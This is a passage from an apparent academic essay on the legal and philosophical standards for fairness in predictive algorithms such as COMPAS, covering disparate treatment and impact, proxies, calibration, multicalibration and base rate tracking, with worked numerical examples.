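No step of the legal test corresponds to error rates, but they can refine the comparison at the first step. Under *Wards Cove*, courts should compare a workforce with the qualified people in the labour market. If "qualified" means people who would have stayed for a year, 14 of the 34 qualified Greens pass the screen (41%), as do 57 of the 62 qualified Blues (92%). The ratio is 0.45, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Each percentage is 100% minus the group's false positive rate, so equal false positive rates amount to statistical parity among the qualified.

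In practice, the employer never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have stayed. Statistical parity is easier to use in court partly because it requires only a record of who applied and who passed.

### The two disparities in the COMPAS dispute

Two disparities are at issue in the COMPAS dispute: a label that predicts less accurately for one race, and unequal error rates. Hellman classifies both as disparate impact. She argues that a designer who cannot avoid both may choose between them without committing disparate treatment.

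She reasons that neither choice requires a racial classification or an intent to discriminate. A designer can aim for equal predictive value without using race as an input. That designer may foresee that error rates will diverge, and a designer who equalises the ratio of the error rates may foresee that the labels will no longer predict equally well. Under *Feeney*, foreseeing a disparity is not the same as intending it, and neither designer makes the choice because of the disparity. She thinks a compromise between the two aims would also be lawful. She is writing about the Constitution, and she acknowledges that either disparity might still need a justification under a statute.

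The argument is convincing about the choice of aim but leaves open how the designer achieves it. A simple way to equalise error rates is to set a different cut-off for each race, and Hellman agrees that this would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it. Moving a single cut-off for everyone would not equalise error rates for COMPAS, because Chouldechova found them unequal across the range of cut-offs. The designer would have to change the inputs or retrain the model. Without explicit use of race, equal predictive value is often easier to achieve than equal error rates, as COMPAS illustrates, so the two options are less symmetrical in practice than the argument suggests.

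The designer's purpose may also matter. Someone who equalises error rates between races wants to change a racial outcome, and white defendants may get more false positives as a result. Hellman thinks the courts would probably not apply strict scrutiny to a neutral tool adopted to help a disadvantaged group. Nachbar reports considerable disagreement over whether adopting a neutral rule to help such a group counts as intentional discrimination.

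A harder problem comes from an earlier part of Hellman's article. She imagines a jury that convicts white defendants only if it is sure beyond reasonable doubt, but convicts black defendants if guilt is more likely than not. That is plainly disparate treatment. She says the two standards can also be described as two ratios of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals, and that subjecting the races to different ratios is disparate treatment too. The corresponding ratio for COMPAS is more than three times as high for black defendants as for white ones, so her reasoning seems to make COMPAS a case of disparate treatment unless something distinguishes it from the jury.

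She answers that the ratio in a confusion table depends on the people being judged as well as on the rule. Suppose a calibrated score gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, and the rule counts everyone at 60% as high risk. In one group, 80 people score 60% and 20 score 20%, while in the other, 20 score 60% and 80 score 20%.

| | Mostly higher scores | Mostly lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 32 of 48 (67%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
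| False negatives | 4 of 52 (8%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 8.7 | 0.19 |

The ratios differ by a factor of about 45, although the same rule applies to everyone. An unequal ratio therefore cannot prove that a tool holds two races to different standards. A court would need to look at the rule itself to establish that.

### Whether a miscalibrated score is disparate treatment

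The philosopher Brian Hedden suggests a different classification, though he is writing about fairness, not legal doctrine. If a score of 7 means a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, the same score is different evidence about each. Hedden says this amounts to "treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). That sounds very much like disparate treatment. If it were, unequal predictive value would fall under disparate treatment and unequal error rates under disparate impact.

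A score can be miscalibrated because it ignores group membership. Suppose a formula uses only prior arrests, and that among people with two arrests, 60% of Greens and 40% of Blues reoffend. If the groups are equally large, the formula will give everyone with two arrests a 50% risk, which is too low for the Greens and too high for the Blues. To score both groups accurately, the formula would need to use group membership or something closely related to it. That correction would be more suspect under disparate treatment law than the original formula.

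According to Chouldechova, initial studies of a risk score that federal probation officers use found that it was calibrated by race but not by sex. Hellman cites researchers who warn that tools that omit sex may overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

Hedden's description fits better when the miscalibration is deliberate. If a parole board added ten points to every Green's score, the board would be treating Greens differently because they were Greens, and the miscalibration would be evidence of it. A claimant could also use an unexplained difference between groups in what the same score means as circumstantial evidence of intent.

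Treating miscalibration itself as the wrong would also condemn many scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that no imperfect score can be calibrated for every group to which a person belongs. The law could avoid part of this problem by considering only protected traits, but a score calibrated for black people and for women could still be miscalibrated for black women.

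### Unequal penalties

Chouldechova puts "disparate impact" in her paper's title but uses the term in her own sense, to mean that a penalty policy has an unintended, disproportionately adverse effect on a group. She measures the effect as a difference in average penalties.

Her simplest policy gives a light penalty L to everyone labelled low risk and a heavy penalty H to everyone labelled high risk. If a share q of some set of people have the high-risk label, their average penalty is

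qH + (1 − q)L = L + (H − L)q.

The difference between black and white defendants is therefore (H − L) multiplied by the difference in q. Among people who are not rearrested, q is the false positive rate (FPR), so

gap = (H − L) × (FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

Among people who are rearrested, q is 1 minus the false negative rate (FNR), so

gap = (H − L) × (FNR for white defendants − FNR for black defendants).

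If the light penalty is 6 months in jail and the heavy one 18 months, ProPublica's counts give these average sentences in months:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Rearrested | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Everyone | 13.1 | 10.2 |

Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more than white defendants with the same outcome. Black defendants who were never rearrested would serve almost as long as white defendants who were rearrested.

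Chouldechova also applied two hypothetical sentencing policies to the Broward defendants, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. One policy imposed either the minimum or the maximum sentence, and the other raised the sentence with each point of the COMPAS score. Under both, black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same outcome, except in the most serious category of charge, which had too few people for a reliable comparison.

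Chouldechova's measure compares only people with the same outcome, whereas the opening step of a Title VII case would normally use figures like those in the bottom row, which cover everyone in each group. Equal error rates would eliminate the gaps she measures but not the overall gap. If both races had a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, black defendants would still serve almost half a month more on average, because more of them were rearrested.

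Chouldechova's definition of disparate impact also has no equivalent of business necessity or of the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Her result does show that the harm depends on how officials use the score. If they give people labelled high risk extra help instead of longer sentences, the same error rates direct more help to black defendants. She therefore treats both fairness and disparate impact as social and ethical questions that no statistic can settle.

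### Scores that never see race

A score can amount to disparate treatment without using race as an input. If officials choose a neutral trait because it will exclude black people, courts treat the choice like an explicit racial classification. The case is more difficult when a model finds such a trait on its own. For example, a lender's model may learn that ZIP codes predict repayment and, because American housing is segregated, reject almost the same people as a model that used race.

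Lawyers and philosophers call a trait that stands in for a protected one a proxy, but they disagree about what makes it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several accounts. On the first, a trait is a proxy if it correlates strongly enough with race or sex. On another, it is a proxy if it helps to predict the outcome only because of that correlation. On a third, it is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out members of a protected group. The accounts differ on familiar examples.

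| Trait and its use | Statistical fit | Information value | Past discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree from a women's college, to predict success as a programmer | Partial: nearly all the graduates are women, but most women studied elsewhere | A proxy if it predicts only by revealing sex | Arguably a proxy, since many other colleges once excluded women |
| ZIP code, to predict loan repayment | Depends on how segregated the area is | Not a proxy, because it also reflects wealth and income | A proxy, because of past housing discrimination |
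| Veteran status, to give preference in *Feeney* | Partial: over 98% of veterans were men, but many men were not veterans | Does not apply, since the state was rewarding service and not predicting anything | Arguably a proxy, since the military capped women at 2% of its strength until 1967 |

Statistical fit is easy to measure, but someone has to decide how strong a correlation is too strong, and in which direction. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court gave weight to the large number of men, as well as women, who did not qualify for the veterans' hiring preference. Checking inputs one at a time also works poorly for a model with hundreds of them, because together they may reveal a person's race even if each correlates with it only weakly.

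Information value comes closer to the reason for banning the protected trait. If a degree from a women's college predicts failure only because it identifies women, using it defeats the ban on using sex. An auditor can test this by adding sex to the model and checking whether the degree still improves the predictions. But most useful traits pass the test because they carry at least some other information, including ZIP codes, which are probably the best-known suspected proxy for race.

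The historical account, which Hellman developed in later work, does cover ZIP codes, but it is too broad. Past discrimination helps explain racial differences in income, education, arrests and health, so a court that adopted this account might find proxies in almost every model. Much of what now counts as disparate impact would then be disparate treatment, and defendants would not have the same opportunity to justify their practices. This past discrimination may still give a lender a moral reason to avoid ZIP codes, whether or not using them counts as disparate treatment.

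American courts mostly look for intent instead. Under this approach, the same ZIP code counts as a proxy if a lender uses it to exclude black borrowers, but not if a model uses it because it predicts repayment.

### Where data mining escapes both doctrines

That leaves many models subject only to disparate-impact law, which may not prohibit them either. Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained the problem to the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. Data mining searches past records for patterns that predict something, such as which applicants will be good employees. Any discrimination that results is usually unintended, so disparate treatment rarely applies. The disparate-impact claim then tends to fail at business necessity, because data mining is designed to make such predictions.

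Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a company that helped employers reduce staff turnover. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of who would leave. It removed distance from its model because neighbourhoods are segregated, so distance can also correlate with race. Other companies kept using it, and an employer that did so could argue that retention matters to the job and that distance predicts it. Barocas and Selbst call such models "too good" because the models accurately reflect a world in which advantages are unevenly distributed. Existing doctrine has no straightforward way to deal with them.

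A claimant could still argue that the employer had a less discriminatory alternative. A model without commuting distance might qualify if it predicted turnover almost as well, and Evolv's decision suggests that such a model was at least workable. The claimant would have to find the alternative and prove its merits, which is difficult without the employer's data.

Other models are "not good enough". They may learn from the records of managers who underrated disabled employees, or from a workforce with too few older people to show what makes older applicants successful. They may also rely on something crude, such as the reputation of an applicant's college. In theory the law handles these models more easily, because a claimant can challenge their accuracy. But if managers' ratings are biased and the employer checks the model against those ratings, the model will seem accurate. It may even satisfy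 predictive parity, because the error is in the definition of a good employee.

An employer could also search for hidden proxies to disguise prejudice, which would be disparate treatment if anyone could prove it. Barocas and Selbst consider this a lesser danger because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an elaborate method.

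The size of the gap depends on how strictly courts read business necessity. The testimony assumes a lenient standard, under which a predictive test need not be perfect. An employer would find a cut-off harder to defend under the minimum-ability standard in *Lanning*, and easier under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 reading of Title VII.

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, trace the difficulty to a conflict between two theories of what discrimination law is for. One is anticlassification, the idea that nobody should be sorted by race or sex. The other is antisubordination, the idea that the law should prevent some groups from being kept in a lower position. A race-blind model that reproduces racial inequality violates antisubordination even though it satisfies anticlassification. They conclude that the law needs "a wholesale reexamination" of what discrimination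 and fairness mean.

Nachbar thinks existing law has most of the answers, because discrimination law developed to deal with institutions that were producing unequal results through impersonal rules long before computers. He regards the law as a side constraint, a limit that people must respect while pursuing some other goal, such as hiring good staff. Within that limit, the law does not require them to make their results as equal as possible. His account explains why a developer who maximises a fairness measure is not simply following the law. It does less to answer Barocas and Selbst, who complain that a harmful model can stay within the limit.

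### Causal definitions

The same confusion table can arise in legally different ways. Edwin Eboigbe of the University of Illinois distinguishes three in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026). If a programmer writes a discriminatory rule, Eboigbe classifies the case as disparate treatment. If a model learns a pattern from skewed data, he classifies it as disparate impact. If a developer chooses inputs or a target without testing their effects, he thinks the case falls under a duty to investigate that the law has barely developed.

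The computer scientists Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim attempt to build this distinction into the measures themselves. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024), they divide the overall gap between two groups according to the causal routes that produce it. Suppose Greens score 2 points higher than Blues on average, for three reasons:

| Source of the gap | Causal route | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk adds points to Greens' scores for being Green | Direct | 0.6 |
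| Police patrol Green areas more heavily, so Greens have more arrests, which raise the score | Indirect | 1.0 |
| Greens happen to be younger, and youth raises the score | Spurious: group and age are associated, but neither causes the other | 0.4 |

Plečko and Bareinboim treat a direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, and indirect and spurious effects as evidence of disparate impact. They also allow for business necessity. If a court accepts arrest records as a justified input, the 1.0 point that comes through arrests no longer counts as disparate impact, which falls to 0.4 points. Under statistical parity, the gap is 2 points whatever its causes.

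These definitions are closer to the legal ones than any comparison of rates is, but they leave out intent. If officials chose arrest records in order to harm Greens, courts would call it disparate treatment, even though the effect is indirect. The division between direct and indirect effects also depends on what the analyst knows. Someone with no data on arrests would count the 1.0 point as part of the direct effect and might wrongly accuse the clerk of adding 1.6 points.

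A deeper objection is that it may be impossible to separate race or sex from its supposed effects. Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, consider a hiring model that favours mathematics graduates. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If that steering is part of what it is to be a man or a woman, a model that rewards mathematics degrees is already responding to sex, and there is no separate direct effect to measure. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that causal analysis can instead study the signals of race or sex, for example by changing only the name on a job application. That works well for a recruiter who reads names, but there is no such signal to change when a model receives only degrees and work histories.

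## The case for calibration and the case against it

A judge who reads that a defendant has a 60% risk of rearrest should be able to take that number literally. Suppose that, among defendants with this score, police later arrest 50% of black defendants and 70% of white defendants. A judge who trusts the score will overestimate the risk for black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants, and correcting the error requires considering each defendant's race. Calibration within groups avoids this problem because it requires the rearrest rate among defendants with this score to be 60% in each group.

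Brian Hedden thinks calibration may be the only statistical measure that a fair predictor must satisfy. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he considers eleven measures and uses a single example to reject the other ten.

### Coins in two rooms

In Hedden's example, everyone in a population receives a biased coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

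Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 people with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Hedden assumes, for simplicity, that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. In room A, 9 of the 12 people predicted to get heads do, and so does 1 of the other 8. In room B, 6 of the 10 people predicted to get heads do, and so do 4 of the other 10.

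| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who get heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 = 87.5% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
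| Share with a prediction of heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predictions of heads per actual heads | 12/10 = 1.2 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The ten rows below the base rate are all measures that someone has proposed as tests of fairness, and the rooms differ on every one. Only calibration holds in both rooms. The differences arise because most people in room A have coins that are easy to predict, while everyone in room B has a coin whose chance of heads is close to 50%. The conflict that Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. identified does not explain them, because the base rates are equal.

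ProPublica's error-rate measures fail, and so does predictive parity, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, because people predicted to flip heads have a score of 0.75 in room A and 0.6 in room B.

Hedden asks whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group. He acknowledges that races are unlike rooms, since race is partly a social creation with a history of oppression behind it, and it affects the circumstances on which a score bases its predictions. He replies that one fair predictor that violates a measure is enough to prove that fairness does not require the measure. That works against the claim that fairness requires the measure in every conceivable case. But a critic of COMPAS can make the narrower claim that unequal error rates are unfair between groups with an unjust history, and Hedden's coin example does not refute that claim. *People are not coins*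 (2022), a reply to Hedden, argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, whereas a tool like COMPAS infers one person's risk from what other people did.

The example doesn't support calibration either, since calibration holds in it only because Hedden stipulates that the labels are accurate. His positive argument for calibration is that a judge cannot take a miscalibrated score at face value. He adds that fairness may require only Chouldechova's weaker form of calibration, in which a score corresponds to the same outcome rate in each group. He thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, because fairness may also require a predictor to ignore group membership and any proxies for it.

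Calibration and blindness to the group can conflict. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that all those in room A had a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B a 30% chance, the only way to calibrate the scores would be to base them on the rooms. Hedden would give up blindness to the group if he had to choose between the two requirements.

### Belief and action

Hellman objects that predictive accuracy bears on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness mostly concerns how to treat people. In one of her examples, a woman finds a live bat in the house where she lives with her baby. The doctor believes the baby is healthy, because it seems very unlikely that the bat had rabies or that it bit the baby without making her cry. The doctor still recommends injections, because untreated rabies is fatal.

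In another example, a juror called Sue is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John in a criminal trial, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but find him liable if Bill sues for damages, where the claim need only be more likely true than not. Her belief is the same in both cases, but the verdicts differ because of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

This can be put as a formula. If p is the probability that someone has the trait, acting as though they do is worthwhile when

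p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, Sue should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In the civil case, where the two mistakes are about equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a case of rabies is 10,000 times as bad as giving needless injections, the doctor should treat any baby whose risk is above about 1 in 10,000.

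But the formula also includes p, so a false belief about p can lead to unfair action. Suppose the judge with the miscalibrated scores detains everyone whose score is above 55%. All the defendants with a score of 60% go to jail, including the black defendants, whose actual risk is 50%. The judge is unknowingly holding black defendants to a harsher standard. Calibration helps a judge apply the same threshold to everyone, though Hellman is right that it does not settle where the threshold should be.

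In Hellman's third example, which compares groups directly, essay questions measure men's knowledge more accurately and multiple-choice questions measure women's more accurately. A professor makes an exam 75% multiple choice, so it is more accurate for women. Hellman argues that whether this is unfair to men depends on whether the errors give them worse grades than they deserve, better grades, or some of each.

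A well-prepared man might object even if the errors favour men, because he cannot distinguish himself from less prepared men with the same grade. Hellman answers that a well-prepared woman has the same problem if the people reading the grades do not know anyone's sex. Both are really complaining that the professor could have set a better exam, and Hellman doubts that anyone has a right to the best available test. She concedes that unequal accuracy could be unfair.

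Hedden could accept most of this, because a predictor can be less accurate for one group without being miscalibrated. His own predictor is right about 80% of the people in room A and 60% of those in room B. The exam example is therefore a stronger objection to predictive parity, which he also rejects, than to calibration. The exam would be miscalibrated if it consistently gave men lower grades than women who knew as much, because a given grade would then indicate more knowledge in a man than in a woman. Hellman's own reasoning suggests that this would be unfair.

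They still disagree about where the unfairness lies. Hedden argues that an unfair decision does not make the prediction behind it unfair, since the fault may be in the decision-maker's policy or in the social conditions that made one group riskier. He compares this to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A government could exempt poor drivers, but he thinks it would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, officials could keep a calibrated score and change how they respond to it, or reform criminal justice. He accepts that such remedies may be politically impossible, or beyond the power of a company that only sells the tool. There may then be good reason to modify or abandon a predictor that is itself fair.

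Hedden also questions whether only actions can be unfair. In 1995 a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington assumed that the historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, worked there, and asked him to fetch her coat. Hedden thinks her assumption would seem objectionable even if she had never spoken to him.

The line between a prediction and a decision is not always clear. Hedden suspects unfairness when a predictor uses different cut-offs for different groups to label people high risk. Yet he lists using different cut-offs to deny bail among the possible remedies for an unjust outcome. If judges deny bail to everyone labelled high risk, the two policies put the same people in jail.

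### When a miscalibrated score discriminates

Sometimes the people who receive scores also act on them, and then a false belief harms them directly. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, give the example of Ann and Bob, who choose films using a recommendation system that shows each of them the probability that they will like a film. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, and Bob does not know this.

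A film they like is worth 1 to them, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. Watching a film with a probability p of pleasing them is therefore worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 50%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. If Bob's scores are all 20 points too high, he will watch every film with a true probability above 30%, and his average gain will fall to 0.21.

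Loi and Heitz consider this discrimination under a definition by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, treating someone worse because they belong to a socially important group is discrimination if that kind of treatment leaves the group worse off, or if the treatment comes from hostility or contempt. The system treats Bob worse because he is a man, and it leaves men in general worse off.

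Equal error rates would not necessarily help a man who receives miscalibrated film recommendations. Men and women might watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the men might have a 10% chance of liking theirs and the women a 40% chance. If a film they like counts as 1 and a film they dislike as −1, a man would lose 0.8 on average from each mistake and a woman 0.2. Miscalibration is harmless here only if it never moves a score across the 50% threshold for watching.

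Loi and Heitz's second example is a judge who denies parole to anyone with a high-risk label. The label comes from a calibrated score, with different cut-offs for men and women chosen so that both sexes have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Because men and women reoffend at different rates, the label cannot be calibrated. Loi and Heitz count a harm of 1 for each person who stays in prison but would not have reoffended, and no harm for anyone else. Since the false positive rates are equal, they conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the judge does not discriminate.

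That conclusion holds only if one compares people who would not reoffend. Suppose the false positive rate is 30% for both sexes, and 60% of men and 40% of women would reoffend. Of every 100 men, 40 would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 12 of them in prison. Of every 100 women, 60 would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 18 of them in prison. The average woman who applies for parole is therefore more likely than the average man to be wrongly kept in prison, even though the false positive rates are equal. So the example supports its conclusion only for someone who thinks that people who would not reoffend are the right group to compare.

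### One person, many groups

Bob also has a race and an age, and his scores might be accurate for people of his race but not for people of his age. Lily Hu builds on this fact in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2025) to argue against the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. She finds this claim in work by both supporters and critics of calibration, including Hedden and Hellman.

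She imagines eight equally large groups of people who all have a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk. The table gives the share of each group who turn out to have the predicted trait.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

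The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her risk is 80% as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a white woman aged 20. Calibration by race does not determine which figure a judge should use.

A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is often unclear which rate gives the probability for that person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The woman at the Cosmos Club used the wrong reference class for Franklin. Most of the staff were black and few of the members were, but the staff wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so his clothes were better evidence than his race.

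Hu argues that if we infer from calibration by race that two people's scores mean the same thing, we assume that race is the right reference class for both. That is very unlikely, since it would mean that no other fact about either person, such as age or disability, should change the estimate. Anyone who had a general method for finding the right class could look up the rate for that class, and would not need the reassurance that calibration is supposed to give.

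She makes a related objection to Hedden's idea of being treated unfairly because of one's group membership. Even if Emily's score is wrong and scores are miscalibrated for women, the statistics alone cannot establish that hers is wrong because she is a woman.

A defender could make the weaker claim that calibration by race makes scores mean the same thing for black and white people on average. Hu thinks this is little comfort to someone with a misleading score. Her numbers also support a stronger objection than she makes, that calibration by race does not guarantee that race is irrelevant to interpreting a score. Once a judge knows a defendant's sex, race becomes informative again. Among women, 70% of black people and 65% of white people have the trait, while among men, 90% of black people and 95% of white people do.

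Even if Hu's argument is right, miscalibration by race can still do harm. If a score overstates the risk of black defendants in general, judges who rely on it will make systematic mistakes about them, whatever the right reference class is for each defendant. Hu allows that calibration may be worth having for other reasons, for example as a diagnostic that helps auditors find some other kind of unfairness.

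### Calibrating for many groups at once

An obvious response is to calibrate for sex as well, and then for other groups and their overlaps. Computer scientists call this multicalibration. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert 2025) explains how to do it. An analyst searches a list of groups for one whose average prediction differs from its actual rate, shifts that group's predictions by the difference, and repeats until no group on the list is far off. The groups can overlap, and they can be defined partly by the scores themselves, such as white men with a score of 80%.

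Each correction improves the predictions' Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the person has the trait and 0 if not). If a group makes up a share m of the population and its predictions are off by d on average, the correction lowers the score by m × d². The score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

In Hu's example, correcting for sex gives every man a score of 92.5% and every woman 67.5%. The scores are now calibrated by sex but no longer by race, since 90% of the black men and 95% of the white men have the trait. Correcting for race and sex together lowers Emily's score to 65%, and adding age raises it to 70%. Correcting for other facts about her might change it again, until the groups become too small to provide reliable rates.

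Roth and Tolbert concede that data cannot solve this problem for a single person. Their claim concerns models that make predictions about many people. They prove that two such models cannot keep fitting all the evidence equally well while disagreeing about large numbers of people. If they could, choosing between them would be arbitrary.

Suppose one hospital model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% chance of readmission and another gives each a 60% chance. Whatever the actual rate is, at least one model is off by at least 20 points. The hospital can treat these patients as a new group, correct whichever model is wrong, and look for the next disagreement. If the models are fairly accurate to begin with, getting them to agree within 5 points for 95% of people takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records.

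This is a good answer to the fear of arbitrary models, but only a partial answer to Hu. She anticipated multicalibration and argued that it can improve accuracy without ensuring that any two people's scores mean the same thing. Two models that agree about Emily may also both be wrong, since both may overlook the same fact about her. The guarantee leaves out up to 5% of people, who could all belong to one small minority. Multicalibration needs more data as the smallest group on its list gets smaller, so it is hardest to achieve for people in several minorities at once. Hu worries about them in particular, because attention to the average member of a group tends to neglect its most marginalised members.

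Multicalibration prevents the systematic mistakes that calibration was meant to prevent, for groups large enough to measure. An analyst who uses it must know people's race and sex, at least when checking the scores, and may also need them to correct the scores.

### Base rate tracking

The variety of groups leads the philosopher Benjamin Eva to a different conclusion. In Hu's account, Eva imagines an insurer that predicts accidents from credit scores alone. The four groups are the same size.

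| | Actual accident rate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The insurer's predictions are not calibrated by age. Among drivers with a predicted risk of 5%, older drivers are safer than younger ones, while among those with a predicted risk of 10%, younger drivers are safer. Eva thinks these errors cancel out, so the insurer is fair to both age groups. He concludes that calibration is not necessary for fairness. He would require fairness only between socially significant groups, such as the young and the old, and not between every subdivision of them.

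Hu doubts that the insurer is fair. An old driver with good credit pays too much relative to a young one, and does not benefit when old drivers with bad credit are undercharged. The insurer also divides young drivers by credit, although credit does not predict their accidents. A real insurer would have other information that did predict them, and Hu suspects that the example seems fair only because the table omits it.

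Eva proposes replacing calibration with base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. The insurer passes because both age groups have the same average predicted risk (7.5%) and the same actual rate (3.75%). Hedden's coins also pass, since each room has an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 50%. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this requirement is strictly weaker than calibration within groups, so every calibrated score satisfies it.

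The stronger form of calibration rules out scores that exaggerate differences in risk, which the weaker form permits. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of people with a score of 80% have the trait, as do 40% of people with a score of 20%. Each score corresponds to the same rate in both groups, but the scores exaggerate the difference between high and low risk. If 80 of 100 Greens have the high score and 80 of 100 Blues have the low one, the average scores are 68% for Greens and 32% for Blues, while the base rates are 56% and 44%. The scores therefore predict a gap of 36 points between the groups, when the real gap is 12.

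This matters for COMPAS, which satisfies only the weaker form of calibration. *Reevaluating COMPAS* uses Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, to examine racial bias in the score. In ProPublica's counts, the share of defendants labeled higher-risk is 24 percentage points higher among black defendants than among white defendants, but the rearrest rate is only 12 points higher. The 24-point gap depends on the cut-off for the label. Base rate tracking does not use a cut-off, but it requires scores that express probabilities, which COMPAS does not produce.

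Eva defends the measure on the grounds that differences in how an algorithm treats two groups should correspond to real differences between them. Hu replies that this has the same flaw as the argument for calibration, since a group's base rate may be the wrong one for a particular member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions Eva's other claim, that it is unfair to treat groups as equally risky when they are not. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose a greater risk than others, and many people consider this the fairest policy.

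Base rate tracking also conflicts with equal error rates. Suppose error rate balance for scores holds, so that in both groups the average score is x among people without the trait and y among people with it. If the groups' base rates are p and q, their average scores are (1 − p)x + py and (1 − q)x + qy, which differ by (p − q)(y − x). Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal p − q, so if p and q differ, y − x must be 1. Everyone with the trait must then score 100% and everyone without it 0%, so only a perfect predictor can satisfy both measures. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates outside such trivial cases.

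### Calibrated scores that disadvantage a group

Even full calibration within groups leaves room for abuse, because a designer can disadvantage a group by leaving out information. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 25%. It has 200 Green applicants and 200 Blue ones. In both groups, 10% of people with a steady income would default, compared with 50% of people with an irregular income.

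| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 100, of whom 10 would default | 150, of whom 15 would default |
| Irregular income | 100, of whom 50 would default | 50, of whom 25 would default |
| Everyone | 200, of whom 60 would default (30%) | 200, of whom 40 would default (20%) |

A bank that scores people by income will lend to the 100 Greens and 150 Blues whose income is steady. Suppose a manager wants to avoid lending to Greens. All the Greens live in the north of the city and all the Blues in the south, so the manager drops income from the model and uses only the applicant's address. Every Green gets a risk score of 30% and every Blue a score of 20%. Each score matches the group's actual default rate, so the model is calibrated, but the bank now lends to all the Blues and none of the Greens. It turns away 100 Greens with a 10% risk of default and lends to 50 Blues with a 50%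 risk.

The manager's prejudice costs the bank money, because 40 of its 200 loans will default, compared with 25 of 250 under the better model. Hedden can reply that the address is a proxy for being Green, and that he never claimed calibration was sufficient. But the same thing can happen without a prejudiced manager or any difference in base rates.

Suppose each group has 100 people with a steady income, of whom 10% would default, and 100 with an irregular income, of whom 50% would, so that each group's overall default rate is 30%. The bank cannot observe income directly, but the Blues have credit records that reveal it. The Greens have no records because banks used to turn them away. The bank therefore gives each Blue a score of 10% or 50% and every Green a score of 30%. The scores are again calibrated, and again no Green gets a loan, while 100 Blues do.

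If the bank had no records for anyone, everyone would score 30% and nobody would get a loan. The Greens are at a disadvantage because the bank knows more about the Blues. An auditor who checked only calibration would miss this, but one who compared false positive rates would see that the bank refuses all 140 Greens who would have repaid and only 50 of the 140 Blues who would have.

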